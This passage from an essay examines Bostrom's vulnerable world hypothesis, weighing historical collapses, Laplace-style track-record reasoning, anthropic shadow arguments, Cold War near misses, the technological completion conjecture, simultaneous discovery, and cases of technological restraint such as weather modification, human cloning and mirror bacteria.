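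Diamond still has defenders, including the archaeologist Jo Anne Van Tilburg, who told Scientific American that the recent work misses some of his nuances because he described a series of destructive changes hastened by European contact, not a single crash. There is also evidence of a severe drought from about 1550, which The Debrief's *Easter Island’s Enigmatic Collapse Was More Complex Than Past Theories Suggest* connects with changes in ritual and politics. Both accounts add a cause that the islanders did not invent, so Rapa Nui is a weaker precedent even if Van Tilburg is right about Diamond.

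*Consequences of climate-driven relocation in the Prehispanic US Southwest* (Ortman 2026) describes a farming society of about 26,000 people at Mesa Verde. By the 1260s, many of them had settled on land that was good for maize only while the rains held. A drought began in 1275 and left up to a third of the population on land that could no longer feed them. Famine followed, then raids, and at least 40 people died in a battle at one village. By about 1285 the region was probably empty, but most of its people had moved some 400 kilometres to the Rio Grande valley, where they were much better off in the long run. Ortman attributes the disaster to drought and to a pattern of settlement that had developed in a cooler, wetter climate.

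Even if Diamond were right about both places, the dangerous technology would have been the axe, and the harm would have come from many people each felling a few trees. That would be a local version of a Type-2b vulnerability rather than a case of a malicious few using an easy weapon.

### What a clean record is worth

A standard way to work out how much comfort to take from a run of safe inventions goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It assumes that every invention has the same unknown chance, *p*, of being a black ball, and it treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the record. For a given *p*, the chance that *n* inventions in a row are safe is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p*, this is 1/(*n* + 1).

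Now suppose that *N* inventions have been safe. The chance that the next *M* will be safe too is the chance of *N* + *M* safe inventions divided by the chance of *N*, or (*N* + 1)/(*N* + *M* + 1). The chance of at least one black ball among the next *M* is whatever remains:

*M*/(*N* + *M* + 1)

After 1,000 safe inventions, the chance of at least one black ball in the next 1,000 is 1,000/2,001, or about 50 per cent. After 10,000 safe inventions, the chance of at least one in the next 100 is 100/10,101, or about 1 per cent.

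The estimated risk for the next century depends on whether we count years or inventions as trials. If each year since the beginnings of agriculture is a trial, there have been about 10,000 safe trials and the next century will add 100, so the risk is about 1 per cent. If each major invention is a trial, and the next century brings as many as all of history so far, the risk is about 50 per cent. Faster research, whether by people or by AI systems, would raise this second estimate by adding more inventions to the same period. Counting more finely makes little difference if we do it for past and future alike, since a million inventions after a million safe ones also give 50 per cent. The estimate depends on how much inventing lies ahead compared with how much has already happened, and we can't settle which unit is right from calendars or patent records.

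A critic might instead object that the count is too high, because most inventions were never candidates for a black ball. The zip fastener, for example, could never have ended a civilization, so its safety is no evidence about pathogens. If we count only inventions that greatly increased destructive power, *N* might be about five. The formula then gives a one in seven chance that the next such invention is a black ball, but with so few trials, that figure comes mostly from the starting assumption.

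That assumption should be questioned more than it usually is. It spreads belief evenly over all values of *p*, so it gives zero probability to *p* being exactly zero, which is what someone who denies the existence claim believes. The probability from the formula therefore approaches 1 as *M* grows without limit, however long the safe record. Since the hypothesis sets no time limit, anyone who starts from a uniform prior has more or less assumed that a black ball will turn up eventually.

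Suppose instead that a person begins with even odds that there are no black balls, and spreads the other half of their belief evenly as before. After 1,000 safe inventions they should be 99.9 per cent sure that there are none, and should put the chance of one in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 2,000. This result favours the critic so strongly because the person began by taking seriously the idea that a third or a half of all inventions might be black balls, which the record refutes and no defender of the hypothesis believes. It is more realistic to compare "none" with the possibility that black balls are rare, say one invention in 10,000. A thousand safe inventions in a row are then about 90 per cent likely, so someone who began with even odds between "none" and "one in 10,000" should still give the second about 47 per cent. Their chance of a black ball in the next 1,000 inventions is about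 4.5 per cent. The hypothesis needs only one black ball, so it does not depend on their being common, and a clean record that is strong evidence against common black balls is only weak evidence against rare ones.

All these calculations also assume that future inventions are like past ones. Future inventions may be safer than the formula suggests, because people tend to find easy things first. People have been combining metal, glass and electric currents for some two hundred years, and a disaster that needed nothing else would probably have happened by now. But future inventions may also be more dangerous. Nobody could release nuclear energy in a weapon until 1945, so the thousands of years before then were no test of what such weapons would do. Bostrom's revised urn, in which some balls are out of reach until people have drawn others, implies that the balls near the top need not be a fair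 sample of those lower down. Neither side can estimate the future risk from the record alone, because any estimate also depends on how unexplored technologies are assumed to differ from familiar ones.

### Whether survivors can trust their own history

One reply to the track-record argument is that extinction leaves nobody to study the past, so anyone who does study it will find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous it was. If this reply worked, the clean record would be almost worthless as evidence.

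*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works this out mainly for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Geologists will never find a crater from a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because humans would not exist today if one had. The absence of such a crater therefore doesn't prove that these impacts are rare. The "shadow" of the title is the part of history containing disasters too large and too recent for anyone to have survived to study them.

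In the simplest version of their model, a catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening, and humanity had a probability *Q* of surviving it. Given that people exist today, the probability that it happened is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*), by Bayes's theorem. If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, the result is about 0.09, so the catastrophe was 5.5 times as likely as survivors would estimate from their history. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe humanity out. A defender of the vulnerable world hypothesis could make the same argument about inventions.

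The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks this is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, since life is more likely to last where deadly events are rare. He shows that in a simple model the two effects cancel exactly, so people can estimate the rate from the record in the ordinary way. He compares this to watching a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, after which one should be confident that the chance of heads is close to zero, though probably slightly above it.

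An observer could have seen the coin land heads but could not have seen their own extinction, so the coin leaves out the feature that made the argument seem special. To address this, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, who is in no danger and learns the history of eruptions on Earth. Jill would have been there to find out if an eruption had ended life on Earth, so she can surely treat life's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare or mild. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. It is hard to see how that difference could bear on volcanoes, so Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

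*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, uses Russian roulette to argue that survival carries information. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and survives. If survival carried no information, the player should be as willing to change guns as to keep the same one. But a player whose policy is to keep the gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving two rounds, while one who changes has about one chance in 1,000, because they are sure to use the dangerous gun once. One commenter objected that people see only the histories in which they live, and so should calculate as if survival had been guaranteed from the start, but later withdrew the argument.

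How a person should reason about having existed at all is still disputed. The post finds that the shadow holds if there are many inhabited planets and if people think of themselves as a random sample of the observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. It considers that "reference class" arbitrarily narrow. With a wider one, such as all observers who ever live, the effect disappears or turns into the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that the future is likely to be short. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026), which is about life elsewhere in the universe, finds that the choice of class makes no real difference provided the class is large enough. Thomas admits that his own argument relies on a contested principle about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. Still, the roulette player who keeps the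 same gun lives longer, so it would be strange if the right theory of evidence recommended switching guns.

But even if Ćirković and colleagues were right, defenders of the hypothesis would gain little here, because civilizational devastation, unlike extinction, leaves survivors to observe it. At Bostrom's threshold, 15 per cent of people die and 85 per cent survive. Suppose the past chance of such an event was 0.5, and so was the chance of a clean record. If each history is weighted by the number of people left to look back on it, the safe history keeps its weight of 0.5 and the devastated one gets 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.425. The probability that an observer finds a clean record is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.425), or about 0.54. If only one person in ten survived, it would be about 0.91.

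Under the 2010 model, the correction factor falls from 5.5 to about 1.09. Even this is too favourable to the defender, because *Q* in that model is the chance that humanity survives at all, and humanity would almost certainly survive losing 15 per cent of its members. The threshold also includes a lasting collapse of the world economy, which might leave nearly everyone alive. Observation selection could matter for the stronger variant of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, but for the version Bostrom defends, people can take the absence of past devastation more or less at face value.

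### Luck in the Cold War

If luck in the everyday sense has helped civilization survive, the likeliest case is nuclear weapons. Bostrom cites Lundgren (2013), who estimated from a set of near misses that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than a 50 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis alone would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including John Mueller and Kenneth Waltz, hold that the probability was very low throughout.

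The absence of such a war does little to settle this. If Waltz and Mueller are right, peace was nearly certain, and if Lundgren is right, it was a little less likely than not. Peace therefore favours the optimists by somewhat more than two to one, which is weak evidence for anyone who already had firm views. The near misses are also open to opposite readings. When an officer recognizes a false alarm and does nothing, a pessimist sees a war that depended on one person's judgement, and an optimist sees a safeguard that worked. Estimating a probability from such incidents requires guessing how often each would have ended in war, and that guess determines most of the answer. Kennedy knew more about the Cuban missile crisis than almost anyone, but he was no more able than later historians to observe how else it could have gone.

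If Kennedy and Lundgren were right, the Cold War would be good evidence that an invention can put its inventors in great danger, and it would make Bostrom's talk of luck much more believable. It would be evidence for a Type-2a vulnerability, in which states have the means to devastate civilization and a reason to use them. But it would not be a precedent for an easy technology. The superpowers had some 70,000 warheads between them at the peak in 1986, and the danger came from fear, rivalry and error among a small number of governments. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed to have had one, although Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried.

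During the Cold War, more people than just the heads of state could have started a nuclear war. Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for much of the period American commanders several levels below the president had authority to launch, and even more officers were physically able to. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases. None of these people used their power. That is mildly reassuring about human motives, but armed forces select and watch their officers, while the argument about easy nukes concerns people who have not been selected and are not watched in this way.

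### Missing trends and unsuspected dangers

If technology were gradually putting mass destruction within everyone's reach, there should be signs of it before a catastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson (2018) notes in a blog post that many people in technology believe it is getting easier for individuals and small groups to do great damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes or computers. He is sceptical, and has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of these harms. He also cites the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 remark that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone who lived 200 or 2,000 years ago.

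He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Anthropic Shadow* and had looked at an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons through history. The index rises faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. A reader of the post replied that weapons can be stolen, so lethality per dollar may be the wrong measure of what a terrorist could get hold of. That is a fair point about existing bombs, but it is not evidence that the damage small actors can do has been rising.

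Hanson's challenge counts against anyone who says the world is already well on its way to easy nukes. He recognizes that Bostrom's article does not say this. The existence claim does not depend on a trend, because a black ball could arrive as a sudden jump. For example, a graph of the most powerful bombs up to June 1945 would not have shown that atomic bombs were coming in August.

Nielsen (2023) replies in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that a danger can remain not only unbuilt but unsuspected until people understand the science behind it. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said that the atomic bomb would "never go off", and that he spoke as an expert in explosives. He had also taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy. Anyone who has not heard of nuclear fission would find it absurd that two inert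 lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when pushed together very fast. A few decades before the bomb was built, almost nobody could have suspected that such a weapon was possible.

Nielsen also invents a planet on which the hypothesis would be true. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, and grains of magnesium lie around like sand, each protected by a thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But someone could set the magnesium alight with a little oxygen and an intense spark. It burns so hot that it would break down the carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, and the fire would spread across the sands. The idea would seem ridiculous to the inhabitants until they knew a great deal of chemistry, and by then the fire would be trivial to start. Their history of safe inventions might be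 as long as ours, and if they applied Laplace's formula to it, they would estimate a low risk right up to the discovery.

The example also weakens the argument that any easy disaster would have happened by now. Nielsen discusses this argument using ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes every ocean it touches. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in the Earth's billions of years, so the fact that ice-nine has never formed is weak evidence that it is impossible. A person who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. New weapons generally come from this kind of understanding, so the long absence of accidents is a poor guide to what a directed search might find. Two centuries of people tinkering with metal and glass are also a poor guide, though a somewhat better one, because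 some of those people knew what they were looking for.

The price of energy doesn't offer much protection either. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion is worth about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the materials and skills they require, and nobody could have known before investigating that there was no cheaper way to make them.

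All this shows that a black ball is possible for all anyone knows, but not how likely one is. What people don't yet know may also be reassuring. Teller's fear of a burning atmosphere looked serious until physicists did the calculation, and the advances in knowledge that produced the real bomb also showed that nobody can make one from a battery and a pane of glass. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with policing and world government as weak as they are now. Nielsen implicitly believed this for most of his life, and now regards the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a range. The magnesium planet is a good reason not to be sure that the Earth is at the friendly end, which is all Bostrom asks of his readers, but it doesn't show where in the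 range the Earth lies.

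## Whether dangerous inventions arrive even when societies refuse them

Even if the Earth does lie near the vulnerable end, people would be safe as long as they never learned how to start the fire. The inhabitants of Nielsen's magnesium planet could safely keep improving their medicine, buildings and telescopes if they left the chemistry of combustion alone. According to the attainment claim, somebody would eventually study it. Bostrom's 2019 article offers little support for this claim beyond the story about Szilard, but he had given a general argument ten years earlier.

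### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, begins with the cautious claim that if technological development continues "on a broad front", people will probably obtain most of the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give them. His bolder claim, the technological completion conjecture, is that if scientific and technological efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

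Bostrom reasons that the short-term direction of research doesn't change which technologies people eventually develop. A funding agency can speed up one capability and neglect another, but the neglected one will still arrive. Someone may reach it through a different technology, or general progress in instruments and understanding may make the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort" succeeds. For example, sequencing a bacterium's genome took a large team about a year in 1995, and one student can now do it as routine work.

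With the conjecture, the argument for the attainment claim runs as follows:

1. Some possible technology would give people the capability to devastate civilization.
2. That capability is important and basic.
3. If development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.
4. So if development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain the capability to devastate civilization.

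Premise 3 is the conjecture. Without it, continued development implies only that people will obtain some new capabilities, which may not include the dangerous one. The cautious version, that people will obtain most capabilities, is too weak to replace it because a black ball could be among the exceptions. A black ball is also more likely than most capabilities to be an exception, since people have a reason to avoid it.

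Premise 2 is easy to overlook. The ability to blow up a city is surely important and basic, but people have had it since 1945. Easy nukes would require being able to do it with household materials, which looks more like a recipe than a basic capability. A defender can reply that being able to destroy a city easily is itself an important capability. But then the conjecture becomes more demanding, since people would have to find the easiest way to do something, not just some way.

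Bostrom says the conjecture is not a tautology, because it could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even as research continues elsewhere. He allows that someone might find the general idea plausible and still look for exceptions. He also accepts that if human history were run again, there might be no industrial revolution, only a slow trickle of inventions. If this is determinism, it concerns which technologies people eventually develop, and leaves open how and when they develop them.

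### Leaving one branch alone

Ćirković objects that the phrase "technological development continues" is ambiguous, and that strictly speaking Bostrom's implication therefore fails. The phrase seems to have at least two readings. On a loose reading, development continues as long as people keep inventing things somewhere. A society that gives up one dangerous line of research still meets this condition, so the attainment claim implies that it will reach the black ball anyway, and only something like the full conjecture could justify that. On a strict reading, development continues only if people keep pursuing every line of research, including the dangerous one. The attainment claim is then almost trivial, but it doesn't apply to a society that gives up the dangerous line.

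Bostrom's article supports both readings. Restricting technological development, the first of his four ways to escape, fits the strict reading, while his remark that people will eventually pull the black ball out of the urn fits the loose one. Defenders who want the hypothesis to be alarming need the loose reading, because otherwise people could escape by closing a few laboratories.

The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that the parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, were so intertwined that in the long run only "a total elimination of all technological progress" would block any one of them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his essay at length. Von Neumann cited military secrecy as evidence. Officials had kept classified science apart from open science for perhaps five years at a time, and he expected an attempt to separate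 useful subjects from harmful ones to fail within ten years.

This is the most direct support for the loose reading, and it is convincing for nuclear physics, where the reactor and the bomb depend on the same chain reaction. But it explains why people cannot avoid learning a principle better than it explains why someone must build the device. Competition between states will often give them a motive to build it, but is unlikely to if the weapon gives its owner no advantage.

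Curiosity might lead scientists to a dangerous invention even if their society refuses it. Nielsen recounts how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, hinted in an interview that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but declined to describe it. A physicist named Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design. Nielsen feels the same curiosity. He thinks scientists find it immensely interesting to ask whether an easy recipe for mass destruction exists, but ought to resist the puzzle. He has also come to doubt that open, aggressive basic research should go on forever. Societies usually ban applications, such as leaded petrol, rather than the underlying science, but such a ban comes too late if the step from the science to the application is short enough.

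Ćirković is more hopeful about selective restraint. He proposes that researchers map possible technologies, identify the black balls and leave them in the urn. Bostrom calls a general halt to technology unpromising. Ćirković replies that repairing a car also looks unpromising to a driver who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic with a good mental map of the parts does it every day. He regards this as "orthogonal" to technological determinism, because a map can show where it is safe to go without making anyone go there.

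Zimmerman needed only a hint, so a map detailed enough to steer responsible laboratories away from a black ball might also show a malicious reader where to find it. A vaguer map would be safer to publish but would put more harmless research off limits.

### Cremer and Kemp on inevitable progress

Cremer and Kemp criticize a whole approach to existential risk, which they call techno-utopian because its adherents measure catastrophe by the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. They treat Bostrom's early papers as its clearest statement. They argue that scholars who take this approach often write as if hazards arise "naturally and apolitically" from technical progress that is inevitable and runs almost by itself, and seldom ask who produces a danger and why. These scholars focus on the hazard and neglect people's exposure to it, perhaps because reducing exposure seems pointless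 when the technology is coming anyway.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that the field has better arguments than bare determinism. Some scholars appeal to military and economic competition, and others think that controlling technology is possible but a poor use of limited money and effort. Cremer and Kemp answer that, whichever argument they use, scholars rarely treat stopping a technology as a serious option. They also find it ironic that many in the field dread a future in which humanity is locked into one course, since humanity is already locked in if people cannot refuse dangerous technologies.

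This is a fair complaint about what a group of scholars has chosen to study. It is a weaker argument against the attainment claim, which could be true even if its believers have stopped asking where dangers come from. "Near-autonomous" also describes Bostrom's view poorly, since he grants in the 2009 paper that technological development may itself depend on social, economic and even personal factors. "Inevitable" is more accurate, because the conjecture does make the outcome inevitable as long as research continues.

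In a note to their 2021 preprint, Cremer and Kemp observe that scholars of existential risk will often consider halting dangerous work in biology but not work on AI. AI is central to the future these scholars hope for, whereas experiments that make viruses more dangerous are not. Cremer and Kemp therefore suggest that the field's determinism may be "prescriptive, not descriptive", reflecting what its members want. But the difference could also exist because AI has much more money and military interest behind it, which would make it harder to stop. The contrast has faded since 2021, as many people in the field have publicly called for pauses in AI development.

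Scholars who criticize the vulnerable world hypothesis by name tend to object on grounds other than determinism. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call it "the most dramatic indication to date" of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. They come nearest to the charge of determinism when they say that the field treats risks as "obdurate facts", a habit they blame largely on its neglect of sociology. Ćirković, who gives Bostrom's wording the closest reading, sets determinism aside. *Why do we need social singularity?* criticizes determinist forecasts about AI for understating how institutions and interests steer technology. It also credits determinism with drawing attention to hard physical constraints. That is a merit, but ruling some things out does not show that people will eventually do everything that remains possible.

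### Simultaneous discovery

The best evidence that dangerous inventions might arrive even when societies refuse them comes from discoveries that more than one person made independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, and three or more in the rest. Merton argued that such "multiples" are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have had more discoverers if others had not stopped work when they saw the result in print.

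Henry Cavendish's career comes close to a natural experiment on this point. In the early 1770s, he found that the force between electric charges falls with the square of the distance, but he did not publish the result. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. Cavendish was one of the ablest physicists of the century, and he kept silent because of his temperament, not because of any danger. His silence delayed the law by little more than a decade.

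More recently, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a public archive of protein structures to identify races in which separate teams worked on the same molecule. The archive records when each team deposited its data, so Hill and Stein did not have to rely on scientists' recollections, and they could include teams that lost.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that Merton's figures are roughly what chance would produce. If 1,000 blindfolded pickers each reach at random for one of 1,000 ripe apples, the number of hands per apple follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one. About 184 apples should get two hands, 61 three and 15 four. Merton counted 179 discoveries made by two people, 51 by three and 17 by four. The fit is close, except that he found more discoveries made by five or more people than would be expected by chance.

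In the same model, nobody reaches for about 368 of the apples. If Price's model is right, the evidence for simultaneous discovery is also evidence that scientists miss a great deal. The share of apples that nobody picks is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the average number of hands per apple. With twice as many pickers, the share falls from 37 per cent to about 14 per cent, and with five times as many, to less than 1 per cent. It approaches zero as *m* grows, which is a simple version of the completion conjecture.

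But this holds only if people reach for every apple. Suppose scientists avoid one branch, so that its apples get a hundredth of the usual attention. With five times as many pickers as before, an average of 0.05 people reach for each apple on that branch, so there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody has picked a given one. Bostrom would reply that the branch sinks as science advances, so that one person reaching casually is enough. He may be right, but the lists of simultaneous discoveries cannot confirm it, because they consist mostly of things that many people wanted to find.

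There may also be far more possible inventions than people can pursue, and *are technologies inevitable* gives reasons to expect this. New technologies often combine old ones. There are about 166 million ways to choose three components from 1,000, and about 167 billion ways to choose three from 10,000. Each invention adds a component, so untried combinations can multiply faster than people try them. An early lead, often gained by accident, then draws still more effort to the few options people have found.

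The outline also gives reasons to think this matters less than it seems. The useful part of the landscape may be small, and people can probably discover the basic regularities of nature by many paths. On this view, the attainment claim is much more likely to hold for some black balls than for others. Any society that developed advanced physics would discover nuclear fission, but a weapon that depended on one peculiar arrangement of ordinary materials, which no theory predicted, might remain undiscovered indefinitely.

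Cremer and Kemp offer some historical evidence on the other side. Glass and steam engines served ceremonial purposes for centuries before anyone put them to practical use. When factories first spread, water mills gave steadier power than steam engines and wasted less energy, but mill owners adopted steam because they could put the engines in cities, where there were plenty of desperate workers. These are good examples of social shaping, but people still got the technology in both cases. The examples show that societies influence when a technology arrives and what it is used for, which Bostrom never denied.

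### Weather, clones and mirror bacteria

A counterexample to the conjecture would be a technology that people could have built but never did. According to *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidates and says that many still need much more analysis. They do, because technologies often fail to appear for mundane reasons. Fashion and ideas of masculinity may have helped the petrol car beat the electric car in the early twentieth century, but the electric car's batteries were also poor.

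Cremer and Kemp's own example is weather modification. The United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia from 1967 to 1972, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and wash out enemy supply routes. After the programme became public, governments negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1976. Cremer and Kemp say the treaty seems to have curtailed further research. It came into force in 1978, and no state has openly used the weather as a weapon since.

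That is almost half a century of restraint, but governments gave up only certain hostile uses of the technology. ENMOD prohibits hostile techniques with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects and expressly permits peaceful ones. China and other countries seed clouds on a large scale to bring rain. Cloud seeding works only modestly, so generals gave up little by renouncing its hostile use. Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. ENMOD therefore counts more against the idea that people are bound to misuse a technology than against the attainment claim.

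Human reproductive cloning is a better case for the critics. The sheep Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in 1996. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning children, and thirty years later nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned child. A company linked to a religious sect announced a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. The obstacles are no longer mainly scientific. In 2013 researchers in Oregon made cloned human embryos to derive stem cells, and in 2018 a Chinese team reported two cloned monkeys.

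Refusal only partly explains why no one is known to have cloned a child. The Chinese team transferred 79 embryos to get two healthy monkeys, and a doctor who accepted similar odds with human mothers would be taking an appalling risk. Few people want a clone, and infertile couples usually have other options. But danger and low demand don't fully explain it either, because some rich eccentrics have paid to clone their dogs. Law and moral disgust have probably kept the few people who want a clone from finding anyone competent to make one. Meanwhile, work on livestock, pets and stem cells has kept improving the technique, much as Bostrom's account of neglected capabilities predicts. Anyone who tried to clone a child today would start from a far better position than in 1996.

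Mirror life is too recent a case to show much about whether refusals last, but it resembles a black ball more closely. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and also the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Some of them had hoped to build mirror cells. The group recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe.

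Here scientists gave up a line of research before anyone had succeeded, because of what success might do, as Ćirković recommends. But they have held back for only two years, and the signatories thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody has yet had to hold back when one would be easy to make. The signatories also saw no need to stop work on individual mirror-image molecules, which could be useful as drugs. That was sensible, but such work will probably make it easier to create a mirror bacterium.

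### One defector and a long wait

Defenders of the attainment claim have an obvious reply to all these cases, which is that restraint has to hold everywhere and a single defector can end it. Bostrom notes that when several people can each take an action independently, the chance that someone does so tends to one as their number grows. If each of *n* laboratories has a chance *p* of breaking ranks, the chance that at least one does is

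1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each laboratory independently has a 1 per cent chance of going ahead despite the others' restraint, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent for ten laboratories, 63 per cent for a hundred, and nearly 100 per cent for a thousand. The standard example of a scientist who went ahead is He Jiankui of China. Most of his colleagues abroad thought it irresponsible to edit the genes of an embryo meant for pregnancy, but in 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, but only after the girls had been born.

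The formula assumes that laboratories decide independently, but they usually don't. They read the same warnings, apply to the same funders, buy from the same suppliers and fear the disapproval of the same colleagues. When shared pressures like these hold laboratories back, adding more laboratories raises the risk much more slowly than the formula predicts. The number of people who could defect also depends on how hard the work is. He Jiankui needed a modest team and some willing couples, whereas a mirror bacterium would need years of expensive work by specialists, most of whom know one another. This protection weakens as tools improve, which also weakens the critics' case.

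A defender can also say that a long delay is still only a delay. Thirty years without a cloned child, or fifty without a weather war, does not show that either will never happen. That is true, but whether restraint must eventually fail depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance that restraint breaks down stays at 1 per cent a year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five. Any constant risk, however small, makes failure certain in the end. But suppose the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every fifty years, as a ban hardens into a taboo that people hardly think about. Then the chance that restraint never breaks down is about 48 per cent.

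So "given enough time, someone will do it" is mathematically certain unless the yearly risk falls fast enough. Better tools raise the risk, as Bostrom's account of neglected capabilities implies, while habit, law and better detection may lower it. The history of cloning suggests that these effects can roughly balance for a generation. That history already counts against von Neumann's expectation that people could not separate harmful subjects from useful ones for more than about ten years. No record is long enough to show which effect is stronger over centuries.

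Bostrom rejects the excuse "if I don't develop it, somebody else will" because timing matters even for inventions that are bound to come. He argues that each researcher has some effect on when a discovery comes, since otherwise their work would be a waste of time and money. Even a month's difference could matter, he adds, if a dangerous technology imposed a serious risk every month until defences arrived. A person can therefore accept the attainment claim and still have good reason not to work on mirror bacteria.

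### Whether "eventually" can be refuted

The attainment claim has no deadline, so no period of restraint can contradict it. If nobody has reached a black ball by the year 3000, a defender can say that it will come later. The completion conjecture is even harder to refute. When a capability fails to appear, a defender can say that the technology was never possible, that the capability was not important and basic, or that research had in effect ceased. *No True Scotland* warns that people who debate the future of technology are quick to dismiss historical cases, and that this can make their theories "functionally unfalsifiable". The cases above show how easily this happens, because a defender can explain cloning by lack of demand, weather war by poor performance and mirror life by lack of time. Each explanation is partly true, but together they let the defender dismiss every apparent counterexample.

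Critics can protect their view in the same way. Whenever a technology does arrive, they can say that it might not have, and nobody can rerun history to check. The surviving evidence is also biased against the case for restraint, because historians know about the secrets that leaked. Bostrom thinks scientists' attempts to censor themselves have mostly been half-hearted and ineffectual, but he adds that a truly successful suppression might leave no trace in the public record.

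Even if no observation could refute the conjecture, it may still be true, and some observations would make it more or less believable. Bostrom's reason for it is that general progress makes neglected capabilities easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough. Researchers could test this by choosing a technology that people have declined to develop, estimating each decade how much money and skill it would require, and seeing whether anyone develops it as those requirements fall. The critics' best example is human cloning. If cloning a child became as safe and cheap as ordinary fertility treatment, and nobody had done it a century later, the conjecture would be much less believable. If someone did it within a few years, the critics could no longer use cloning as evidence against the conjecture.

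## Whether ease and destructiveness belong to the technology or to its social setting

For a Type-1 vulnerability, Bostrom requires a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that the few people who want to devastate civilization very probably will. This wording treats ease and destructiveness as properties of the technology. But how easy a technology is to use depends on the user's training and tools, so somebody could develop a dangerous capability that few others could use. If ease depends on the society, the urn metaphor is misleading, because a ball's colour would depend partly on who drew it.

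Destructiveness also depends on the setting. Severe cholera can kill half of untreated patients but fewer than one in a hundred of those rehydrated promptly, so the same bacterium is far deadlier where there is no clinic. The death toll from a man-made pathogen would likewise depend on hospitals, crowding and how fast governments reacted. Bostrom partly accepts this, since he says a vulnerability can close once protective technology becomes affordable. Critics have much more evidence that ease depends on the setting than that destructiveness does.

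### What written instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain through practice and contact with practitioners, and that written instructions do not fully convey. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it, and nobody learns to ride from a manual. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. He found none that had succeeded by using published articles alone. The successful ones had all been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser.

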